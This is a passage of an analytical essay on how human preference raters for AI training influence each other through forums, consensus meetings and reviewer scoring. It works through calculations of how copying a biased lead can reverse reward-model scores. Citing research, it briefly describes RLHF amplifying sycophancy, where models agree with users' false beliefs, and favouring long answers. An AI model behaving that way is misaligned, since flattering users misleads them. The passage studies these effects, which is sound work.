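That defense is weaker for preference labels, because one shared taste can decide the votes on hundreds of pairs. Score a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0, and suppose the pool splits evenly on every pair. The similarity between two raters is then twice their agreement rate minus 1, so the threshold of 0.85 means agreeing on 92.5% of pairs. Two strangers who each pick the longer answer 97% of the time, independently of each other, agree on about 94% of pairs, which is enough to get them flagged.

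The same threshold misses partial copying. If a rater copies a friend on half of the pairs and judges the rest independently, their similarity is only 0.5. If two raters follow the same forum rule on one pair in ten and judge the rest independently, their similarity is about 0.1. If almost everyone follows the rule, the average on those pairs shifts toward it, so subtracting the average removes the evidence of the rule's influence.

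Raters who don't know each other can now also submit matching answers because they asked the same chatbot. One contractor told 404 Media that colleagues on OpenAI projects use AI "all the time", even though it is banned. A similarity test couldn't distinguish these raters from friends who copy each other's answers.

In *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, Song, Liu and Zhang later pointed out that most methods for inferring the correct label from several workers' answers still assumed that the workers were independent.

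### What workers gain from talking

Banning workers from talking to each other would keep some mistakes from spreading, but it would also prevent corrections. Many Indian workers on Mechanical Turk had to answer questions about American slang, appliances and places. Anand, a student in Chennai, kept a handwritten sheet by his desk on which his friend Raja had explained, among other things, how to search spreadsheets for US cities and states. Anyone can check whether a city is in Ohio, so this kind of help should bring separate groups of workers closer to the same correct answer.

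Raters can also find out from each other that a task is faulty. If ten of them report the same broken link, they learn that the problem isn't on their side, and a manager who reads the channel can fix it.

Workers also use these contacts to protect themselves. Yin and colleagues mention Turkopticon, a site where Mechanical Turk workers rate requesters on fairness and prompt payment. In AI training, it can be hard to know whom to complain to. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by the Dutch research center SOMO of at least 30 intermediaries that five large technology companies together used for data work. Kenyan workers have formed the Data Labelers Association to press for better treatment, as Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*.

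Gray and colleagues therefore propose separating tasks that workers may do together from tasks that need independent answers, and explicitly telling workers not to collaborate on the latter. For preference labels, a developer could forbid raters to discuss the pair they are comparing but still let them talk about pay, broken tasks and how the software works.

None of these studies measured whether forums make labels more or less accurate. Connected workers in Yin and colleagues' study had a slightly higher average approval rate than unconnected ones (98.6% against 97.4%), and more of them (11.4% against 6.9%) had Amazon's "Masters" status, a sign of high-quality work. But better workers may be more likely to join forums. Approval shows only that a requester accepted the work. If requesters accept whatever matches the majority, following a popular post raises a worker's approval rate even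 when the post is wrong. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues measured how far copying moved the average rating, but product ratings have no correct answer to compare that average with.

An employer that runs its own chat channels could measure the effect, since it has both the messages and the labels. It could take the pairs that Dan's reply covers and compare how raters labeled them before and after he posted it, using raters in another channel as a control. The people who wrote the guidelines could then label a sample of those pairs without seeing the thread, to check whether Dan had moved the raters closer to the intended meaning of "helpful".

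## Commercial rating work: consensus meetings and layered review

Some companies make comparing notes part of the job, whereas Mechanical Turk workers did it on their own initiative. On September 11, 2025, the Guardian published a report by Varsha Bansal on people who rate the output of Google's AI for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. GlobalLogic gives the same case to more than one rater, and those whose ratings differ meet to reach a consensus.

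One worker told Bansal that in practice the more domineering rater prevailed. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies the human work behind AI, said that people with more motivation or more cultural capital, such as education, may sway the decision in such groups.

This is plausible, since the hospital physicians also came to agree with their partners without agreeing much more with anyone else. But only one of the ten workers Bansal interviewed made this claim about the meetings, and the report has no labels from before and after a meeting. A rater who lost an argument may remember the winner as domineering even if the winner was right. Impressions of dominance can also be wrong, since the quieter partner often prevailed among the Danish essay raters.

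Google told the Guardian that the ratings do not directly affect its models. If Google uses them only to measure how well its products work, a domineering rater would distort those measurements rather than a reward model's scores. That could still do harm, because a company comparing two versions of a chatbot with distorted ratings may release the worse one.

Some GlobalLogic staff also did work closer to training. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25 "super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate. He graded and rewrote AI answers and drafted detailed instructions used to train Google's products. This doesn't show that ratings from consensus meetings trained a model.

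### Who decides when raters disagree

In The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot* (June 2024), Allison Harbin, another GlobalLogic worker, says that people higher up had the final say when Harbin's colleagues disagreed on how to word an answer. One example was the answer to a question about why Asia's aging population is a bad thing. Harbin says the same people had the final say on the chatbot's ethics and were not ethicists.

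The two accounts may describe different teams or different periods, but how disputes are settled affects the labels. A person with the final say decides every dispute, while if 30 raters meet in random pairs, even a domineering rater takes part in only about one dispute in 15.

Like GlobalLogic, Uber expects some of its raters to talk. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre relays a report on contractors who trained AI for Uber, three of them on Google projects. Uber told two of the contractors that at least 70% of their working time had to fall within Pacific business hours so that they could collaborate in real time and attend regular meetings. The report doesn't describe what they discussed in the meetings.

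In 2025 GlobalLogic also restricted some of its workers' conversations. Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, reports that a union complaint on behalf of about 1,800 employees accuses the company of banning talk about wages on its internal forums while allowing other topics unrelated to work. According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic later told content moderators not to ask each other too many questions, but still expected them to be 97% accurate.

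Colleagues' labels might be more independent if they talked to each other less. But a moderator who can't ask a colleague may ask the lead instead, which would bring the team closer to a star network with the lead at the center. Fraizer adds that GlobalLogic planned to have low-level leaders oversee performance reviews, so the person who answers a rater's question could also influence that rater's review.

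Some raters may also share mistakes because they consulted the same chatbot. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater and union member quoted by the Communications Workers of America, says raters were told to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, instead of doing their own research. A second rating or a consensus meeting won't catch a wrong date if both raters got it from Gemini, and the product they are rating may contain the same mistake.

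### How a client's reading reaches the annotators

The most detailed fieldwork on layers of review predates today's chatbots. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that label images for clients. One, in Buenos Aires, had around 200 workers, mostly young people from very poor neighborhoods. The other, in Sofia, had about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East. The researchers conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers of larger labeling companies and with staff at a Berlin company that buys labels.

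In one project in Sofia, annotators outlined each damaged area in photographs of cars, then recorded the type and severity of the damage. Eva, the company's founder, dealt with the client. Ali, an annotator who also ran the project, translated her briefing into Arabic, answered questions on Slack and reviewed everyone's pictures daily. If the labels were visibly inconsistent, he called the annotators into the office to work on them together.

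Eva called these sessions "alignment meetings" and thought them necessary because two people can interpret the same picture differently. Marking damage is "not just choosing A or B", she explained. (Preference raters do just choose A or B, but the better of two answers can be as open to interpretation as the edge of a dent.)

Ali knew the labeling instructions but not what the client wanted the labels for. He reviewed the work of all five annotators on the project and answered when one asked about a doubtful scratch, so he could have kept their labels consistent while misjudging what the client needed.

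In Buenos Aires, a potential client asked the company to count and classify the vehicles in footage of a gas station, and left the categories to the annotators. They soon wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. Annotators suggested categories, and the team leader and Nati, a quality analyst, approved them. Even with this freedom, Nati said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most".

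Questions at this company normally went from the annotator to a reviewer, then to the team leader, the quality department and finally the client. Elisabeth, a reviewer, recalled being certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

She was probably right to give way on that kind of label, because the category exists for the client's product and the client can decide whether an SUV counts as a car. But if a developer wants to learn which of two condolence notes its users prefer, raters who try to guess the developer's wishes won't help, because the developer doesn't decide what users prefer.

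Another project in Sofia produced no disagreement. Annotators looked at faces and recorded each person's sex, age group and ethnicity, choosing from seven ethnicities the client had listed in an email. When asked how he could tell whether a woman was over 65, Ali zoomed in near her eyes and said everything was clear. None of the annotators had asked him a question about the project. The lack of disagreement shows only that nobody challenged the categories, not that the categories suited the faces.

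Miceli and colleagues found that annotators at both companies usually took their doubts to a superior instead of settling them with each other. Managers and workers both tended to define quality as doing what the client expected. The researchers call this an imposition of meaning, but add that most annotators didn't experience it that way. The hierarchy also helped orient people, and several said clear instructions made their work easier.

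The study is limited as evidence of herding. Miceli and colleagues deliberately chose companies with clear hierarchies, where they expected to trace decisions to particular people. They also had trouble interviewing many of the Sofia annotators in English. Above all, they didn't compare labels from before and after review, so the study shows how one person's interpretation can spread through a company but not how many labels it changes.

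They propose that a dataset's documentation should include details such as who resolved discrepancies and who decided whether a label was correct. For the question about cooked rice, the documentation would then record that the lead had ruled for answer B. A developer could count how many labels depended on that lead's rulings and send some of those labels to someone else.

### Reviewers who set a rater's score

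Some companies turn a reviewer's opinion into a score for the annotator. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project in which people marked personal information in text. Candidates needed a quality score of at least 85% to start work. Two annotators labeled each task. The project accepted their labels if they agreed closely enough (at least 85%, depending on the locale) and otherwise sent the task to an expert reviewer. Quality reviews also set each annotator's score during the project.

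*StarFlow* (2025), a paper on a model that turns sketches into structured workflows, describes a labeling company that put every annotation through at least three review stages. The researchers call these stages independent and credit the process with reducing inconsistencies. But a specialist who checks an existing annotation may follow it, as second readers in breast screening sometimes did. Inconsistencies would also fall if annotators learned what the reviewers liked.

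Workers often don't know what their scores depend on. The union Communications Workers of America and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. Only 14% found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The figures aren't representative, because the organizers recruited people through social media and worker networks. The union is also trying to organize the industry. Still, the results suggest that many raters have to work out for themselves what a reviewer wants.

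A former worker at Outlier, a platform for AI training work, told the union about having a response marked down by a reviewer who, unlike the worker, was not an expert in business. The worker said managers often avoided the effort of a proper appeal and advised people to raise their average by doing more good work. The worker also said the projects were subjective, "but they like to say it is objective".

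A high target leaves little room for disagreement with a reviewer. Suppose a project measures accuracy on choices between two answers by comparing each rater's choice with a reviewer's, and the reviewer is right 95% of the time. A rater who never makes a mistake will score 95%, which is below the 97% that GlobalLogic expects of its moderators. (Neither Fraizer nor Communications Workers of America explain how GlobalLogic calculates that figure.)

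### When reporting the worse answer earns a better score

Suppose a rater is 70% sure that answer A is better but expects the reviewer to choose B 60% of the time, perhaps because B is longer. If the rater gets a point for matching the reviewer, reporting A earns 0.4 points on average and reporting B earns 0.6. The rater's own confidence affects these averages only as a clue to what the reviewer will choose.

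A cutoff can make this small difference decisive. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 of the rater's labels. On 80 straightforward pairs, the rater's honest choice matches the reviewer's 95% of the time. The other 20 are like the pair just described.

| | Rater reports own choice | Rater reports the reviewer's likely choice on the 20 doubtful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on 80 straightforward pairs | 76 | 76 |
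| Matches on 20 doubtful pairs | 8 | 12 |
| Quality score | 84% | 88% |
| Better answer chosen on the 20 doubtful pairs | 14 | 6 |

If the cutoff is 85%, the honest rater fails and the other rater passes, even though the honest rater's labels are better. The table gives averages and assumes the rater's confidence is well founded, meaning that A really is better on 70% of the doubtful pairs.

An unreliable reviewer isn't enough to create this problem. If the reviewer is right with probability r whichever answer is better, and the rater thinks A is better with probability p, then

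P(reviewer chooses A) = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

With p at 0.7 and r at 0.8, the probability is 0.56 + 0.06, or 62%, so reporting A is still the better choice. The probability stays above one half whenever p and r are both above one half. The rater gains nothing by switching from A because nobody can predict which pairs the reviewer will get wrong.

Now suppose the same reviewer automatically picks the longer answer on 35% of pairs and judges the rest on their merits. If B is longer, the probability that the reviewer chooses A falls to 0.65 × 62%, or about 40%. The rater can predict this bias and has a reason to adopt it. Scoring raters by agreement therefore encourages them to repeat a reviewer's systematic errors, but not random errors, which they can't predict.

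Blinded review doesn't prevent this, because a rater can learn the reviewer's leaning from earlier weeks' corrections. A developer who later compared the rater's first label with the reviewer's would see two people agreeing without having seen each other's answers.

A score can also make a pool more uniform when every rater reports honestly. If two raters are equally accurate but only one shares the reviewer's liking for long answers, that rater will score higher. The other is more likely to fall below the cutoff and lose the work. Losing work can be costly, since 31% of the people in the union's survey had been suspended at some point, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. (The survey doesn't show how many suspensions resulted from low quality scores.)

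### Why managers score raters anyway

A company that pays people to work at home needs a way to find those who aren't reading the answers. Comparing their labels with a reviewer's does this well, even if the reviewer makes mistakes. Suppose the reviewer is right 90% of the time and a careful rater 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 74% of pairs, while someone who clicks at random will agree with the reviewer on 50%. A hundred checked labels are usually enough to tell the two raters apart.

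Reviewers may also know things that raters don't, because they have often seen more examples and may have heard from the developer what a vague guideline means. Eva said that problems with labels came more often from misunderstanding the requirements than from laziness, and a reviewer can correct a misunderstanding. If raters use the same scale differently, the developer has good reason to want them all to follow the reviewer's definitions.

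These arguments are strongest when the reviewer is more accurate than the rater or has the authority to define the right answer, and weakest for someone like the Outlier worker. If their mistakes are unrelated, a rater who is right 95% of the time will agree with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time on only 86% of pairs. A less able rater who has learned to predict the reviewer can score higher. The score is useful for catching careless raters but much less useful for ranking good ones.

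*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), following a 2021 book by Munro, recommends using agreement together with verified "ground truth" answers. This changes the rater's incentive. Suppose half of the doubtful pairs that count toward the score have verified answers, and the rater can't tell which. Reporting A now matches the answer key 55% of the time (the average of 70% and 40%), while reporting B matches it 45% of the time. In this example, honest reporting scores better as long as more than a third of such pairs have verified answers.

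For that to work, the verified pairs have to resemble the doubtful ones. If the verified pairs all depend on a checkable fact, such as the footnote in the Sunday timetable, raters can learn to read footnotes carefully and still follow the reviewer's taste on everything else. For many matters of taste, the only substitute for a verified answer is the verdict of many people who judged separately, which is expensive to collect.

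Appeals are another remedy. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a paper on an open dataset of human preferences, reports that one of the two companies managing its annotators, Translated, lets annotators appeal bad reviews and ratings. In the original example, a rater who reports A and appeals every mismatch would do better than one who reports B if more than a third of the appeals succeeded. That calculation ignores the time an appeal takes, and a rater who expects the next reviewer to share the first one's taste won't appeal.

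### No direct measurement among preference raters

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of social influence among people who compare AI answers. Such a study would randomly assign some raters to see or hear another person's choice, or to expect to be scored against it, and measure the effect on their preference labels. The accounts from GlobalLogic and Outlier make herding plausible but give no estimate of its size.

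*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) comes close, but it examines whether an assertive tone or complex language makes people more likely to believe an AI answer, rather than how one rater influences another. The closest trial of influence in discussion is still *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, whose participants were reviewing research papers at ICML and weren't scored on whether they agreed with a superior.

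Companies may already have the records to test this directly. Scale AI, the other company that managed annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, runs discussion channels with trained moderators. Any project with review tiers could keep both the rater's original label and the reviewer's. When raters move to a new reviewer, the developer could check whether the labels they give before review drift toward that reviewer's usual choices. Assigning the new reviewers at random would rule out managers having matched people with similar tastes.

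Drift alone wouldn't show whether a rater had learned something or was protecting a score. To find out, the developer could randomly mark some pairs as not counting toward anyone's quality score. A rater persuaded by the reviewer should choose the same way on those pairs as on the others, while one who was only matching the reviewer to protect a score would have no reason to keep choosing B, provided they believe the pairs don't count.

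## A worked example: one lead rater's taste in a pool of preference labels

Without a published copying rate for preference raters, we have to assume one and calculate its effect. The rates in this example are invented unless we cite a source.

Five raters judge the same pairs of answers. Working alone, each rater picks the better answer 70% of the time. A lead, who is also right 70% of the time, has already judged every pair, and the raters can see the lead's choice. Each rater copies it with probability c = 0.5 and otherwise reports their own judgment. The lead doesn't vote.

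Voting theorists call this the opinion leader model. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, traces it to a 1989 paper by Boland, Proschan and Tong, who also assumed the leader was exactly as accurate as the voters.

An accuracy of 70% is about right for difficult professional work. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had practicing attorneys compare legal documents that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys preferred the document of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons. (The intended order came from the prompts, so an attorney who disagreed with it wasn't necessarily wrong.)

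### Five raters and a lead they can see

If the raters work independently, their majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309

four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360

five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which raters are right. The total is 0.837, so the majority is right on 83.7% of pairs. Two raters agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²).

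With copying, we have to treat the lead's correct and incorrect choices separately. When the lead is right, a rater is right by copying (0.5) or by judging alone and getting it right (0.5 × 0.7), for a total of 85%. When the lead is wrong, only the second route is left, so the rater is right 35% of the time. Putting 0.85 and then 0.35 into the same sums gives the other rows:

| | Lead right (70% of pairs) | Lead wrong (30% of pairs) | All pairs |
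|---|---|---|---|
| One rater right | 85% | 35% | 70% |
| Two raters agree | 74.5% | 54.5% | 68.5% |
| Majority of five right | 97.3% | 23.5% | 75.2% |

The last column weights the other two by 0.7 and 0.3. Individual accuracy stays at 70% and agreement rises by 10.5 percentage points, but the majority is right 8.5 points less often. Copying raises the majority's accuracy slightly on the 70% of pairs where the lead is right, but lowers it much more on the 30% where the lead is wrong.

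Two raters share the lead's mistake through copying only if both copy, so the correlation between their errors is c², or 0.25. In the earlier example of one rater copying another, the correlation was c because only one of them had to copy. Karge also derives c². These five raters count as 2.5 under the formula for the effective number of raters.

Hiring more people makes matters worse. With 15 raters the majority is right 73.4% of the time, and as the pool grows its accuracy falls toward 70%, because a large enough majority simply repeats the lead's vote. Karge gives a limit on copying below which a growing majority still approaches certainty:

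c < Δ / (Δ + 1)

Δ is the probability that a rater working alone is right minus the probability that they are wrong. For these raters Δ is 0.4, so the limit is about 0.29. Above that limit, most raters report the wrong answer whenever the lead is wrong.

### A lead who likes long answers

So far the lead's mistakes have been random. Now suppose the lead overrates long answers. The longer answer is worse in a fifth of the pairs, and on those the lead is right only 20% of the time, while raters working alone are right 60% of the time. On the other pairs the lead is right 82.5% of the time and the raters 72.5%, so everyone still averages 70%.

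Consider the fifth of pairs with a longer, worse answer. Independent raters reach a correct majority on 68.3% of them. With c = 0.5, a single label is right with probability

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

When the lead is right, each rater is right 80% of the time and the majority 94.2% of the time. When the lead is wrong, the figures are 30% and 16.3%. The majority's overall accuracy is therefore

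0.2 × 94.2% + 0.8 × 16.3% = 31.9%

Agreement on these pairs rises from 52% to 60% while the majority's accuracy falls by more than half.

On the remaining pairs, copying raises the accuracy of single labels from 72.5% to 77.5%. Over the whole dataset, single labels are right 70% of the time with or without copying, so a developer who checked a random sample against an answer key would not notice the effect unless they sorted the sample by which answer was longer.

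The correlation between raters would not reveal the problem either. It is 0.17 on pairs where the longer answer is worse, according to Karge's formula for a leader whose accuracy differs from the voters', compared with 0.25 in the example without a bias. It is lower because the lead is wrong so consistently on these pairs that the lead's choices vary less, so the raters have less variation to share.

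How an answer looks seems to influence experts. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,804 choices that clinicians made between AI answers to medical questions. Surface features, including length, explained slightly more of the variation in those choices than the clinicians' ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. But the surface features also included clarity and completeness where clinicians had rated them, and a good answer should have both.

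### How the score gap changes sign

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first answer. If 60% of labels on the pairs with a longer, worse answer favor the better one, the fitted gap is

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = +0.41

With copying, 40% of labels favor it:

ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41

The reward model now scores the longer, worse answer higher. The calculation averages the gap over many such pairs and assumes that the reward model can't distinguish the pairs the lead judged correctly from the rest. A developer who keeps only the majority label for each pair gets a larger reversal, from +0.77 to −0.76.

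More comparisons don't help, because they only reduce sampling error. With one label on each of 100 such pairs, the fitted gap would usually fall between −0.8 and 0. With 10,000 it would usually fall between −0.45 and −0.37. The larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the preferences the raters reported, but those reports are still wrong 60% of the time.

More raters per pair don't help either. As their number grows, the majority's accuracy on these pairs falls from 31.9% toward the lead's 20%.

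Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a related result for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the labelers' preferences exactly. The reward model then scores agreement above correction, on average, if and only if the labelers' average log-odds favor agreement. This average can favor correction even when agreement wins most comparisons, because a few very strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

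### What a model trained against the scores would learn

Developers usually train a chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength λ (lambda) for moving too far from its starting point. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows that, in the ideal case, changing the score gap between two answers by Δr multiplies the odds between them by e^(Δr/λ). Here copying changes the gap by 0.81, so at λ = 1 the odds of the worse answer over the better one are 2.25 times what they would be with independent labels.

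Suppose the untrained chatbot writes the better answer and the longer, worse one equally often, and nothing else. After training, it would write the better answer this often:

| Penalty λ | Scores from independent labels | Scores from labels that copy the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |

With a weak penalty, training amplifies a modest bias in the labels. Labels that are wrong 60% of the time produce a model that is wrong 88% of the time on such questions.

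The habit would probably extend to questions the raters never saw. If the longer answer is better on most of the other pairs, copying raises the gap in its favor there too, from 0.97 to 1.24. Longer answers then earn higher scores in both groups, and the chatbot learns to write long answers whether or not the length helps.

Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to check the direction of such changes. For questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then tested another way of using scores, in which a model writes several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. As the model wrote more answers, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others.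 This supports the claim that reward scores affect a model's behavior, but the researchers didn't examine where the labelers' preferences came from.

The evidence on length in real preference data is mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research that found training greatly amplified a slight preference for long answers in the data. In the data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. This lean is much weaker than the one in the example, though an average over all pairs can hide a strong lean in some of them.

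Developers also know about length bias and try to correct for it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model rewarded verbosity, while newer ones can overcorrect and penalize it. A lead's taste for something like a friendly opening sentence might be harder to remove, because nobody would be looking for it.

### One lead's share of a dataset

Many projects collect only one label per pair, so there is no majority to outvote the lead and no disagreement to send to an arbiter. Suppose the lead reviews 20% of the items and enters the final label on each. On the other 80%, raters report what the lead would have chosen with probability c = 0.3, perhaps because they remember a ruling from a meeting. The lead then determines

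0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

or 44% of the labels. The project's records would show the lead's name on only 20%.

On the pairs where the longer answer is worse, labels are now right 0.44 × 20% + 0.56 × 60% = 42.4% of the time, and the score gap is −0.31. The gap changes sign once the lead determines more than a quarter of the labels on these pairs. If the lead enters 20% of them directly, a copying rate of just over 6% among the remaining raters is enough to cross that threshold.

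A tier of reviewers adds to the lead's share. If the lead enters 20% of the labels, reviewers who copy the lead half the time enter 30%, and raters with c = 0.3 enter the other 50%, the lead determines 0.2 + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.5, or half of the dataset.

### How good the lead has to be

A more accurate lead can make copying worthwhile. This is how often a majority of five raters is right if each of them is right 70% of the time alone, with no special class of long answers:

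| Lead's accuracy | c = 0 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | No copying, lead's vote added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83.7% | 77.1% | 67.8% | 60% | 83.7% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 80.9% | 75.2% | 70% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 83.7% | 84.6% | 82.6% | 80% | 88.1% |
| 90% | 83.7% | 88.4% | 90.0% | 90% | 92.5% |

At c = 0.25, copying helps if the lead is right more than about 78% of the time. This threshold rises to about 82% at c = 0.5 and about 84% at c = 1. Copying a lead who is right 80% of the time therefore makes the majority slightly more accurate at c = 0.25, but less accurate at c = 0.5 and c = 1.

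The last column is the strongest argument for hiding the lead's choice. The lead has judged every pair anyway, so the developer can keep the raters blind and count the lead's judgment as an extra vote. The best weight for that vote is ln(L/(1 − L)) divided by ln(0.7/0.3), where L is the lead's accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the lead's vote is worth about 2.6 rater votes, so the lead's choice wins when the raters split three to two but loses if at least four disagree. Weighting the lead's vote this way beats copying in every row, though the developer needs some idea of how accurate the lead is.

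A lead with high average accuracy can also be biased on some kinds of pairs. A lead who is right 90% of the time overall could be right on only 20% of one tenth of the pairs and 97.8% of the rest. If the longer answer is the worse one throughout that tenth, and raters working alone are right on 60% of those pairs, copying the lead at c = 0.5 still reduces the majority's accuracy there to 31.9%.

### Two pools with separate leads

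The hospital physicians and the mock grant panels suggest a test that needs no answer key. The developer splits the raters into two pools with separate leads, has both pools label the same pairs, and compares agreement within each pool to agreement between the pools.

In the original example, without the taste for long answers, two raters from the same pool agree on 68.5% of pairs. Two raters from different pools copy different leads, whose mistakes are unrelated, so they agree on only 58%. The 10.5-point gap comes from the pairs on which both raters in a pool copy their lead. They both copy with probability c² = 0.25, and they would otherwise have disagreed on 42% of those pairs (0.25 × 42% = 10.5%).

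If both pools have the same lead, raters from different pools also agree on 68.5% of pairs. The gap disappears even though everyone is copying just as much. It also disappears if the pools have different leads who always make the same choices, for example because both pick the longer answer. The absence of a gap therefore doesn't prove that raters are judging independently.

Light copying is also hard to detect. Because the gap depends on c², a copying rate of 0.15 produces a gap of only 0.9 points. At that rate, a developer would need more than 20,000 pairs for each of the two comparisons to make the expected gap twice its standard error. If c is 0.5, fewer than 200 pairs per comparison would be enough.

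Sorting the pairs by length makes the test more informative. Suppose the first lead has the taste for long answers, while the second is no more biased than the raters. When the longer answer is worse, the first pool would pick it 60% of the time and the second pool 40%. The developer wouldn't know in advance which longer answers were worse, but could look for pairs on which the two pools tend to pick different answers and ask someone outside both pools to read them.

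### Why held-out labels miss the problem

Developers often test a reward model on labels held out of its training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if those labels come from the same pool, they contain the same bias. On the pairs with a longer, worse answer, a reward model that always scores the longer answer higher would match 60% of the held-out labels, while one that always scores the better answer higher would match 40%. The developer would therefore choose the wrong model. Labels from raters who had never met the lead would reverse the two figures.

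A small trusted set can also help find the biased labels. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how much each training label increased a reward model's error on such a set. They took 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers. Their trusted set held 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and short. The method found the flipped labels more reliably than the alternatives they tried, including asking OpenAI's GPT-4o.

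Min and colleagues also ran the method on the original labels, and people who checked 100 of the flagged comparisons judged 47 to be mislabeled. These comparisons were flagged as suspicious, so 47% is not the dataset's error rate. The researchers had to know they were looking for a bias toward length to build the right trusted set. A developer who doesn't know the lead's taste could use a general set of independent labels, but this might detect a narrow bias less well.

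### Which assumptions are realistic

The two assumptions that matter most are that labels can shift in one direction and that raters have a fixed accuracy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk examine the first in a different setting, proposing that stress or distressing material may shift raters' preferences, for instance toward answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters affected this way, and their probability of choosing an answer changes by δ, the average probability across all labels changes by f × δ.

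The same formula applies when raters copy a lead. On the pairs with a longer, worse answer, f is the copying rate of 0.5 and δ is −0.4, the difference between the lead's 20% and the raters' 60%, so the average falls by 20 percentage points. The shift is the same size whether or not raters' errors are correlated.

Their paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but does not show that stress changes preference labels. Their illustration uses a shift of 3 points, which changes a score gap by 0.12 when raters would otherwise be evenly divided. They note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among the people who label preferences for chatbots. The direction of the argument is sound, but the 20-point shift is a choice made for the example.

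The assumption of fixed accuracy looks less plausible. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't record a settled preference. In one dataset, annotators scored how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. When the same person scored two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. In another dataset, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

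Picking the better of two answers may be easier than giving scores like these. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. So a more realistic pool might be right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 50% on the other half, which still averages 70%. Independent majorities are then right on only 74.6% of pairs, because voting doesn't improve accuracy on the pairs where each rater is right half the time. If the lead finds the same pairs hard, copying at c = 0.5 reduces this to 72.0%. The loss is 2.6 points instead of 8.5, so the first calculation probably overstates the harm from a lead with no particular bias.

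Varying difficulty also raises agreement without any copying. Independent raters in this pool agree on 66% of pairs, almost as often as the copying raters in the first example. Comparing pools can still reveal copying, because raters who copy separate leads agree on 74.5% of pairs within a pool and 66% between pools.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that annotators who were less consistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the others, and that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be an effect of the scale, since random mistakes on a prompt that deserves a score near 100 will mostly lower the score. Either way, errors that look random in one person can move a group's average in one direction, so the assumption that raters' own mistakes cancel out is too generous.

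The example also assumes that raters are equally likely to copy whether their own choice is right or wrong. In Becker, Guilbeault and Smith's experiment, people changed right answers less often than wrong ones. Suppose raters copy 40% of the time when their own choice is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Without a bias toward length, individual accuracy then rises from 70% to 74.2%, but the majority's accuracy still falls, from 83.7% to 79.6%. With the bias, 45.6% of labels are right on pairs where the longer answer is worse, so the score gap is still negative, at −0.18.

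The copying rate is the least certain number. If copying entirely explains why English screening readers agreed more often with recalls they could see, their copying rate was about 0.15. At that rate, the majority in the unbiased example is right 82.6% of the time, about one percentage point less than with no copying. On the pairs with a longer, worse answer, 54% of labels are right, and the score gap shrinks from +0.41 to +0.16 but stays positive.
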